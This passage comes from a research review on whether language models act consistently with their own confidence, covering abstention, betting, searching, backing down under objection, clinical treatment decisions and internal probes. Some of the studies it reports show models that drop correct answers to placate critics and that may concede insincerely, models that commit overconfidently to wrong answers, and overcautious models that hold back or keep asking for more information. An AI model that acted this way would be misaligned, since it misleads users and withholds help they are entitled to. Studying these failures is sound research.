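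*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers on multiple-choice questions that had no right option. According to Moon, an instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did. But a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost at most 2, so abstaining made sense only below 33% confidence. A model that assumed one of the options was right would often have had good reason to guess.

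Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 48% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention therefore depended much more on a model's general readiness to answer than on whether the options included a right answer.

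A model that rarely declines to answer may be acting consistently with its stated confidence. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, GPT models were among those that abstained least, and they also seldom stated low confidence. Models in general abstained more and stated lower confidence on harder questions, as expected if both reflect the same uncertainty.

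*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 legal questions that asked it to choose a court's holding, meaning the legal point that the court decided. When none of the options was right, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 in those wrong choices. Making it abstain when its stated confidence was below 0.90 removed many of the errors, but finding a cut-off that worked required labelled examples.

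*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tests models on criminal investigations in a simulated city. A wrong identification scores lower than no answer, and the instructions encouraged abstention. The same model abstained more than any other. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol abstained on the shooting cases, where every model that answered lost points, but also on a home-identification task that most models solved. Each model attempted each type of task only once. The GPT-6 models' abstentions probably reflect both some ability to detect what they couldn't establish and a general tendency to decline.

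## Bets, searches and challenged answers

Besides withholding an answer it doubts, a model can bet little on it, look it up, or give way when someone objects. Pal and colleagues tested these three behaviours in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. Their seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. All are well behind the best models of late 2026.

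### Bets against a market price

The bets were on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and had opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. A model first gave its own probability. A second prompt presented the forecasters' probability, 45.4% for this question, as a market price and required the model to bet some of an imaginary $100 on Yes or No.

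The right bet depends on the goal, which the prompt also stated. To maximise its average winnings, a model should stake everything on the side it thinks is too cheap. To maximise the average logarithm of its money, which makes heavy losses count for more, it should follow the Kelly criterion, a formula from gambling theory. If p is the model's probability for Yes and m is the price of Yes:

if p > m, bet the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) on Yes

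if p < m, bet the fraction (m − p)/m on No

A model that thinks Yes is 60% likely should therefore bet 0.146/0.546 of its money, or about $27.

It can be right to bet against the more likely outcome. A model that gives Yes a 48% probability rates No as more likely, but Yes is still the better buy if a ticket that pays a dollar costs 45.4 cents. Pal and colleagues' definition is sound because it counts a bet as consistent when the market price of the chosen side is below the model's own probability for that side. However, some of their captions describe inconsistent models as betting against the side they believe in, which could wrongly suggest that they counted bets like this one as mistakes.

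By this definition, no model matched its own probabilities on more than 79% of bets, whichever goal and confidence measure Pal and colleagues used. The GPT models bet on the wrong side most of the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were on average further from the bets their probabilities implied than bets of zero would have been.

Perhaps the models didn't know how to bet. To check, Pal and colleagues had them bet on a fair coin, with the price of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral always chose the right side and bet perfectly when the goal was average winnings, but all their Kelly amounts were wrong, by $8 to $21. Llama chose the right side but bet the wrong amounts, and Gemma chose the wrong side in two of the four set-ups. (One of the worked examples in the prompt was itself wrong. For a 15% belief and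 a 25% price, it recommended $13.30 on No, but the Kelly criterion gives $40.)

However, the coin toss can't detect one likely misunderstanding of betting. A model may understand its own probabilities but think it should always back the likelier outcome. With a fair coin, neither outcome is likelier, so the model may fall back on the price and choose correctly. But if it gives an event a 20% chance and the price is 10%, it will bet on No when it should bet on Yes.

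### The price as evidence

The market price is also evidence, because it reflects the estimates of more than 100 forecasters. A model given that price should usually move its own estimate towards it, and the betting prompt presented the price before the instruction to form an estimate. The probability the model stated earlier may therefore differ from its estimate when it bets.

Moving partway towards the market price could explain bets that are too small. If a model starts at 60% and gives the price equal weight, its new estimate is 52.7%, and its Kelly bet falls from about $27 to about $13. But it should still bet on Yes, because an estimate that moves only partway towards the price stays on the same side of it.

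A model that fully adopted the market's estimate would have no reason to prefer either side. Since it had to bet, it might choose arbitrarily and match its original probability about half the time. But the models' choices were not arbitrary, because the correlation between a model's choice of side under one goal and its choice under the other was about 85% to 90%. This consistency, together with the GPT models' match rate of under 50%, suggests a systematic error, such as backing the more likely outcome or revising the estimate past the price. Comparing each bet with the estimate the model formed while betting would help show which.

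Models look much more consistent when they state their confidence and make their decision together. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write computer programs. Each contract paid $1 for success and carried a $1 penalty for failure, so it was worth accepting at 50% confidence or more. Each model received 512 series of nine contracts, chosen so that it could complete about half of the contracts. For each one, the model gave its probability of success and accepted or declined. It learned the result after each attempt.

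All the models made decisions that roughly fitted their stated probabilities, but they did badly because those probabilities were too high. GPT-4.1's confidence hardly fell over the nine contracts, and it roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

This is good evidence against a general split between what models say and what they do, but the test was fairly lenient. Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's attitude to risk from its choices, so they could count a cautious refusal as rational. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated confidence, and the simple 50% rule would probably class some of its refusals as mismatches. A model may also make its decision fit a probability it has just written down, though Pal and colleagues' models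 had less opportunity to do this.

### When a search is worth making

In the second experiment, Pal and colleagues let the models check their answers with a search tool. They reasoned that a consistent model should search less often when it is more confident. They sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence and calculated how often the model didn't search in each group. The score is the rank correlation between confidence and this rate. It is +1 if the rate rises with each step up in confidence and −1 if it falls with each step.

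Whether a search is worthwhile also depends on the tool. Suppose it returns the right answer with probability a, a search costs k points, and the model always gives the answer that the tool returns. As in the threshold rule, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs λ. Searching has an expected score of a − (1 − a)λ − k, and answering unaided has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ. Searching is therefore better when

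c < a − k/(1 + λ)

A model whose search tool is always right should search whenever its confidence is below 95%, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and a search loses 0.1. If searching carries no penalty, the model should search unless it is completely certain, so a model that searched every time would be acting sensibly even though its confidence had no effect on what it did.

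Pal and colleagues don't assume that any particular search rate is correct, but their score requires the rate to vary with confidence. A model that always searches can't be scored, because its search rate never changes. A model whose search rate fell steadily from 99% to 98% as its confidence rose would score +1, while one whose rate rose from 98% to 99% would score −1. Both would search almost every time, so a low score is evidence of a fault only if unnecessary searches waste resources or the tool makes mistakes.

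### Holding an answer when told it is wrong

In the third experiment, a model answered a question and then received a reply such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", whether or not this was true. Pal and colleagues recorded whether the model kept its answer. The questions covered obscure facts, school arithmetic, graduate-level science and the output of short computer programs. The score was again the rank correlation across ten confidence groups, between confidence and how often the model kept its answer.

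| Model | Consistency, by token probabilities | Answers kept | Extra answers kept when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 66.1% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 68.9% | 16.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 65.5% | 17.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 61.5% | 14.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 57.6% | 33.6 points |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 62.6% | 17.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 38.8% | 16.7 points |

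The last column gives the difference between how often a model kept right answers and how often it kept wrong ones. GPT-4o mini had the best consistency score but the smallest difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lower consistency scores but was by far the best at keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones. A user would probably prefer Gemini's behaviour. Gemini's token probabilities may have been a poor measure of whatever it was relying on.

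On obscure facts, Llama's score depended heavily on how its confidence was measured. Using token probabilities, the score was −0.89, meaning Llama was more likely to drop an answer the more confident it was. When Pal and colleagues used repeated sampling instead, the score was +0.64. Both scores come from the same answers and retreats, so the negative one doesn't prove that Llama acted against its own confidence.

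The wording of the objection also made a large difference. On the science questions, Gemma kept 87% of its right answers after one phrasing and 33% after another. One phrasing might suggest more knowledge of the subject than another, but Gemma had no good evidence of how much the user knew.

Pal and colleagues tried to make the open models more consistent. Telling the models to keep beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about others raised Llama's average sampling score from 0.59 to 0.75. Asking for a stated confidence improved the sampling scores of all three open models but lowered the token-probability scores of two. In the first version of the paper, they also added a pattern to the models' internal activity that distinguished keeping an answer from changing it. This raised Mistral's score on the science questions from −0.47 to 0.46. They reported such gains on datasets where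 the models had scored poorly, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second measurement anyway.

Across all three experiments, models that did better at a task were usually more consistent on it. Consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and 0.17 with calibration. For the bets, the first version gives correlations between consistency and calibration from −0.46 to 0.25, each based on seven models. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The results are good evidence that a well-calibrated model can still behave inconsistently, but they only weakly support the claim that calibration and consistency are unrelated.

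### How much an objection should count

When a user says "that's wrong", it is hard to say how much confidence a model should lose, because the user hasn't shown how often they are right. The first version of Pal and colleagues' paper suggests that models have trouble even with ordinary evidence. The models estimated whether a patient had diabetes, first from some of the patient's medical measurements and then from all of them. Every model except GPT-4o was less accurate with all the measurements.

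*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) gave models a critic of known reliability, which made it possible to calculate how much an objection should lower a model's confidence. Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence from the token probabilities of the options, after adjusting them to fit its accuracy.

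In a second prompt, Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that another model had chosen the same option or the opposite one, or they hid the other model's choice. They also gave the other model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The other model didn't exist, so they could give it any answer. In half the runs the prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Gemma had no other record of that answer.

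Bayes' theorem gives the confidence that a model should have in its first answer after an objection. If its confidence was c and the critic is right with probability a:

new confidence = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer, and a critic that is right 60% of the time says the answer is wrong. The probability that the model is right and the critic is wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The probability that the model is wrong and the critic is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, which is still high enough that it should keep its answer.

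With two options, a model should switch to the critic's answer only if the critic's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. The calculation above assumes that the model and the critic make mistakes independently, but this rule gives the answer more likely to be right even if they often make the same mistakes.

Gemma switched far too readily when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Critic's accuracy | 90% confidence should fall to | A model should switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
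|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 86% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 79% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the clearest evidence of a fault. The prompt stated that 50% accuracy was chance on a two-option question, so Gemma should have ignored a critic with that accuracy. Yet Gemma switched answers more than half the time when its confidence was below 77%. The other rows are slightly weaker evidence, because a critic that is right 60% of the time overall may be right more often on easy questions, where Gemma is also more confident. But the critic would have to be right more than 90% of the time on those questions to justify switching at 90% confidence.

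Averaged over all levels of accuracy, an objection lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the overreaction to objections may come from training on human preferences, which can make models sycophantic, or too ready to agree with people. But they point out that a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement.

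### The pull of a visible answer

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it was shown its first answer, compared with 32.5% when that answer was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people who come to think better of an option because they chose it. To test whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer, they inserted wrong answers to a very easy question, which of two numbers was even. Gemma changed 74.5% of the inserted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so its responses still depended on the question. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed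 the answer in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when no answer was visible (31.3%).

Gemma's errors partly cancelled out when it could see its earlier answer, as a model can in an ordinary chat. After an objection, its confidence in that answer was on average 9 percentage points higher than Bayes' theorem implies. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was 30 points too low. Confidence that is nearly right on average can therefore result from both excessive attachment to the first answer and overreaction to criticism. GPT-4o showed both biases too. OpenAI's o1-preview was also less likely to change its answer when it could see it, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its confidence.

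Together, these biases could explain why a model can seem certain in one message and back down in the next. They don't fully explain why a model would abandon an answer after saying it was 95% confident, since Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities rather than by asking the models how sure they were. If a model has said it is 95% confident that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494, and the only other possible date is 1492, it should switch only if its critic is right more than 95% of the time, which is unlikely for an anonymous user who gives no reason.

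### Why a retreat isn't epistemic akrasia

A model that switches from 1494 to 1492 after an objection has made the mistake of giving the objection too much weight. It isn't epistemically akratic, because that would require it to still believe 1494 while judging that belief unjustified. Its attitudes are consistent with each other both before and after the objection.

On the defeat view, Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, should also lose confidence in her calculation. But she has good reason to distrust it, whereas Gemma loses confidence when a critic gives it hardly any reason for doubt.

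The case is different if the model only pretends to agree, writing 1492 to placate the user while still relying on 1494. This would be insincere, but akratic only if the model also judged that its evidence didn't justify believing 1494. Token probabilities can't distinguish a polite concession from a real change of mind, because they measure only how likely the model is to write each answer. A researcher could instead ask the model how many years passed between Columbus's first voyage, in 1492, and the treaty. If the model answers two, it is still using 1494.

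### Naming the right treatment without choosing it

Models can also fail to act on a good answer when nobody has objected to it. In a study of cancer care published in August 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues found cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision didn't adopt it. Their paper, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions, 1,586 from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, and the rest from published reports of colorectal cancer cases.

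The mismatch occurred in 3.1% to 9.1% of decisions, depending on the model. It was most common in cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus (9.1%) and GLM-5 (8.4%). Often the guidelines allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the correct one but then asked for more information. In other cases, the model identified the genetic marker that should decide the treatment but recommended several treatments side by side.

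Zhang, Li and colleagues call this a "knowledge-to-action gap" and describe it as a failure of decision. But a model can list the right treatment among three options while being uncertain which is best, and asking for more information would then match that uncertainty. The study didn't measure the models' confidence. Two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the scoring program's verdicts that they could assess, but they checked whether it had marked the decisions correctly, not whether the models had endorsed a treatment in their reasoning.

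It is also unclear how often the models were wrong to hold back. The largest group, 920 questions, concerned treatments that the guidelines equally permitted. Zhang, Li and colleagues first say that these questions require the model to choose the treatment that suits the patient, but later include them among the 84% of guideline questions on which a model should request more information before acting. If the later description is right, some of the apparent failures to commit may have been sensible.

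More decisive models had a smaller gap but made more dangerous mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, but on 20.9% of guideline questions it acted when it should have stopped or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 did so on 20.6% of them, and the seven more cautious models on 4.2% to 7.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped to ask for evidence 4 times, compared with 155 times for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model also answered fewer guideline questions correctly, 15.8% against 23.0%.

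## What a stated confidence measures inside the model

A model may say it is 70% confident and then answer a question when the stakes justify answering only at 91% confidence or higher. It may produce the number and the decision by separate processes, or both may come from one internal state and the model may handle the stakes badly. We can't tell which from its words and choices alone. In two studies published in 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind measured models' confidence before offering them the chance to abstain, and altered the models' internal activity to see whether their decisions changed.

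### Predicting which answers a model will withhold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a four-phase experiment, mainly on GPT-4o. In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, with no option to abstain, and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence in each answer from its token probabilities, which they rescaled using other questions so that confidence matched accuracy. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to state its confidence on a scale of ten labels.

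The researchers had good reason to measure confidence before setting a threshold for answering. Once a prompt sets one, the model's probabilities already reflect its decision, so using them to predict abstention would have been nearly circular. In the last phase, GPT-4o's abstentions correlated at −0.91 with the confidence measured during that phase, but at only 0.11 with the threshold in the prompt.

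The second phase repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. The researchers then fitted a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

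P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence)))

For GPT-4o, b₀ was 2.75 and b₁ was −4.87. These values imply that it abstains on about 69% of questions at 40% confidence and 24% at 80% confidence. It is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is 2.75/4.87, or about 56%. The paper puts this point at 77%, using a version of the statistical model that also includes question difficulty. The cut-off is therefore uncertain, but in both versions GPT-4o abstains less as its confidence rises.

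GPT-4o might have declined questions because of their type rather than its confidence. To check, the researchers added measures of each question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. It still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than the average abstention rate and 1 means predicting perfectly.

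Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 80B and DeepSeek 671B, though their abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The results therefore come only from models that abstained fairly often.

In all four models, stated confidence and token-probability confidence each improved the prediction when the other was already known. The contribution of stated confidence is surprising because it was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC for correctness was between 0.53 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

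### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstention

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so in the third phase the researchers changed Gemma 3's internal activity directly. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged Gemma's activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the difference couldn't simply reflect whether its answers were right or wrong. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on 500 new questions, a technique known as steering.

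Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push, which means many of the extra answers were wrong.

This is strong evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability of abstaining. The steering direction may therefore partly represent readiness to abstain, and if so, steering would change abstention even if it left confidence unchanged.

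A further analysis doesn't remove this worry. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so a shift of probability between abstaining and answering is nearly the same as a change in its choice.

### Following a stated threshold

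In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to estimate silently the probability that its answer was right. The model was then to answer if this was above T% and otherwise to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The researchers added T to the logistic model, which yields the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

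switching threshold = a + b × confidence

A model that follows the instruction exactly has a = 0 and b = 1. For GPT-4o, a was −97.6 and b was 1.80, so at 80% confidence its switching threshold was −97.6 + 1.80 × 80, or about 46%. The last column of the table, calculated from the fitted curves, shows how gradually each model responded.

| Model | b | Switching threshold at 80% confidence | Rise in T that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
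|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-follower | 1 | 80% | none |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 109 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 81 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 46 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 86 points |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none came close to switching abruptly from answering to abstaining. At 80% confidence, the fitted curve shows GPT-4o declining about 24% of questions when the threshold is 10% and still answering about 20% when it is 90%. DeepSeek had the most accurate switching threshold but the most gradual response. Some of this gradualness may come from the measurement, because confidence recorded in the first phase is an imperfect guide to the model's confidence when it decides, so even a sharp rule would look gradual.

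Gemma's figures also depend on a favourable prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Moon's small models were similarly sensitive to wording, so one prompt is a poor guide to whether a model can apply a threshold in general.

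### The gap between predicting decisions and predicting truth

A model's stated confidence can help predict whether it will abstain, even when it is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how general this is. A model first answered a question, then gave its confidence in response to a separate prompt that did not mention abstention. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit by showing it to an imaginary user or to abstain by replying "I don't know".

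Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each measure of confidence. One measures how well it separates the answers the model committed to from those it withheld, and the other how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

decision–truth gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

On short factual questions, Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.53, a gap of 0.26 before rounding. Its token probabilities predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, so the gap was slightly negative.

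Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two sets of questions, for a total of eight comparisons. The gap for stated confidence ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 with the ten labels, and from −0.05 to +0.25 with a scale from 0 to 100. The gap for token probabilities was between −0.06 and +0.02 in six comparisons, and was +0.10 and +0.14 in the other two. Four reasoning models, tested on four benchmarks each, had a positive gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand behind its answer.

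### Why a simple threshold produces the same gap

A model can also have a large gap when it is perfectly calibrated and always acts in line with its confidence. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in half of its answers and 80% in the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. It commits to an answer only when its confidence is at least 70%. Every answer it commits to then has higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. But some of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.62. The gap is 0.38, larger than any in the eight comparisons.

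Kumaran acknowledges this problem and tries to solve it by splitting stated confidence into two parts. The first is the part that a straight line, fitted separately for each model, predicts from the token-probability confidence. The second is the residual, which is the stated confidence minus that prediction. If the line predicts 0.75 and the model states 0.85, the residual is +0.10. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and would predict neither the model's decisions nor its accuracy.

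With the ten labels, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When a model stated more confidence than its token probabilities predicted, it was therefore more likely to answer instead of abstaining, but no more likely to be correct. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing the part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

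This rules out random error that affects only the report, but not error that affects both the report and the decision. For example, a famous name among the options might make a model overconfident when it reviews its answer. The model would then state high confidence and commit whether or not the answer is right, and the token probabilities from when it answered may not reflect that overconfidence. The residual would predict commitment but not correctness, even if the stated confidence was the model's actual estimate of correctness. Kumaran allows that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. The results fit both a model that reports its readiness to commit and one that misjudges its answers and acts on the misjudgment.

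On either reading, if a model states 95% confidence and then commits to its answer, a user shouldn't treat these as two independent signs that the answer is right, because both may depend on the same mistake.

### The state that follows an answer

Kumaran then looked for a common source inside Gemma 4, using a probe to read the model's internal activity just after it answered, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. The probe predicted the later decision about whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but it predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the information about the decision therefore arises as the model processes the options and its answer.

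Kumaran chose this position because earlier work on Gemma 3 had found that activity there helps produce the stated confidence. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the same work found that models evaluate their answers this way even when nobody asks how confident they are. If so, a stated confidence would be a partial report of an evaluation the model has already made, rather than something it makes up when asked.

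The paper's steering experiment also avoids a weakness of the earlier one, because Kumaran sorted the questions by stated confidence instead of readiness to abstain. Kumaran subtracted the average activity on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones to get one direction, and did the same with token-probability confidence to get a second. Kumaran then removed everything the first direction shared with the second, and applied the rest of the first direction while Gemma 4 decided whether to commit.

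Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The part specific to token probabilities also changed abstention, so the decision to abstain seems to depend on both stated confidence and token probabilities. The evidence for a separate stated-confidence direction comes from 200 test questions and only one model, because the two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

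These results are only indirectly relevant to akrasia. Agolli's test requires changing a model's judgment about its answer without changing whether it keeps the answer, and vice versa. Kumaran measured how steering affected abstention but not stated confidence. If steering changed both together, that would suggest they share a source. A mismatch between them would then need another explanation, such as a misjudgment of the stakes.

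### Errors that a probe detects and the model doesn't report

A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error that don't show in its stated confidence or its decisions. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a mistake in an earlier step. For example, if a step should have given 12 × 8 = 96, the model's previous turn might show 97 or 960 instead.

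In all five models, a probe trained by Goel and colleagues distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. It still detected corruption when they trained it on four types of error and tested it on a fifth, so it wasn't just recognising one type of mistake. But the same probe was near chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was no better at predicting this. It took only two values, and the answers were wrong about equally often at both.

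The word "knowing" in the title is too strong. The probe shows that information about the mistake is present in the model, but Herrmann and Levinstein would count it as a belief only if the model used it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models judged a step to be wrong and continued anyway, which would be closer to akrasia.

Acting on the warning was also difficult. When the probe detected a problem, Goel and colleagues tried telling the model to recheck its work, but this made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. A better method was to generate several continuations and keep the one whose internal activity looked least like an error. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method corrected four answers and made none wrong, but four corrections are too few to show that it is safe.

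Gemma 3's internal activity shows little sign of reliably tracking which answers are right. A probe that read this activity just before the model answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and its scores didn't improve predictions of abstention that already used both measures of confidence. Other activity at the same point did improve those predictions, but the researchers couldn't identify what it represented. In both Gemma models, internal activity predicted abstention much better than correctness.

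### Good ranking with a badly placed cut-off

Confidence can determine which answers a model withholds first without determining how many it withholds. So confidence could drive abstention even though the models Wang and colleagues tested hardly abstained more as the penalty for an error rose.

Suppose a model has three answers, with confidences of 40%, 70% and 95%, and withholds only the first, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds. At a penalty of 1, the threshold for answering is 50%, so the model decides correctly. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, so the model should also withhold the second answer. A researcher who measured only the ranking would correctly conclude that confidence guides the model's decisions, but would miss that the model ignores the stakes, which a researcher could find by varying the penalty.

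Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to a real case, because it was tested in both kinds of experiment. On Humanity's Last Exam, Kumaran found that its stated confidence tended to be higher for answers it committed to than for those it withheld (AUROC of about 0.7). Yet it committed to 82% of its answers, and only about 36% of those were right. When Wang and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark, raising the penalty hardly changed how often it abstained. The prompts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

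The prompt's wording can move the cut-off, however. Kumaran also ran the experiment without the warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, while the AUROC of its stated confidence for abstention changed only from 0.71 to 0.76, so the cut-off moved a long way but the ranking stayed largely intact. Removing the warning barely affected Qwen 3 235B, run without reasoning, which abstained on 9% of questions with it and 10% without it.

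The experiments show that confidence helps predict which answers models withhold, that steering changes abstention in two Gemma models, and that a stated threshold changes it in four models. They don't show that a single model both ranks its answers well and uses a cut-off that ignores penalties, because neither DeepMind study used penalties. That combination is an inference, though it explains the results well.

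The claim that models follow a stated threshold more easily than they derive one from a penalty is also an inference. It is supported by the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested, which also abstained more as a stated threshold rose. But Moon's small models hardly responded to a stated threshold, and Gemma 3 responded only after a change of wording. The arithmetic is unlikely to be the main obstacle for models that can solve graduate-level science problems. Perhaps they can work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence, but do so only when the prompt tells them to.

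Smolin and Wilder compared stated thresholds with error costs only up to 33%. Repeating the comparison at 91% and asking some of the models to write down the threshold before deciding would test whether models fail to derive the threshold or derive it but don't apply it.

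## How agents act on what they have called uncertain

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as placing orders or running code, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare an agent's conclusions with its actions. If they don't match, the agent may have misread its situation, misjudged how to respond, or known what to do and done something else.

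### The knowing-doing gap

Researchers call the last of these failures the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model, in a game with coloured buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A standard algorithm for such games, called UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button:

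score = average payout so far + a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often

The bonus puts a value on learning about unfamiliar buttons. The prompt told Gemma to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Gemma's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it pressed the best button it had already tried (58%) far more often than the one with the highest score (21%). The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but the pattern is the same.

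Gemma's main difficulty was that it was slow to try new buttons. When the game began with one press of every button, it did almost as well as the algorithm, so it could use what it had learned about them. Its slowness to try new buttons isn't clearly practical akrasia, since Gemma could calculate what the algorithm recommended without judging that it was the best press.

### Noticing a problem and paying for it

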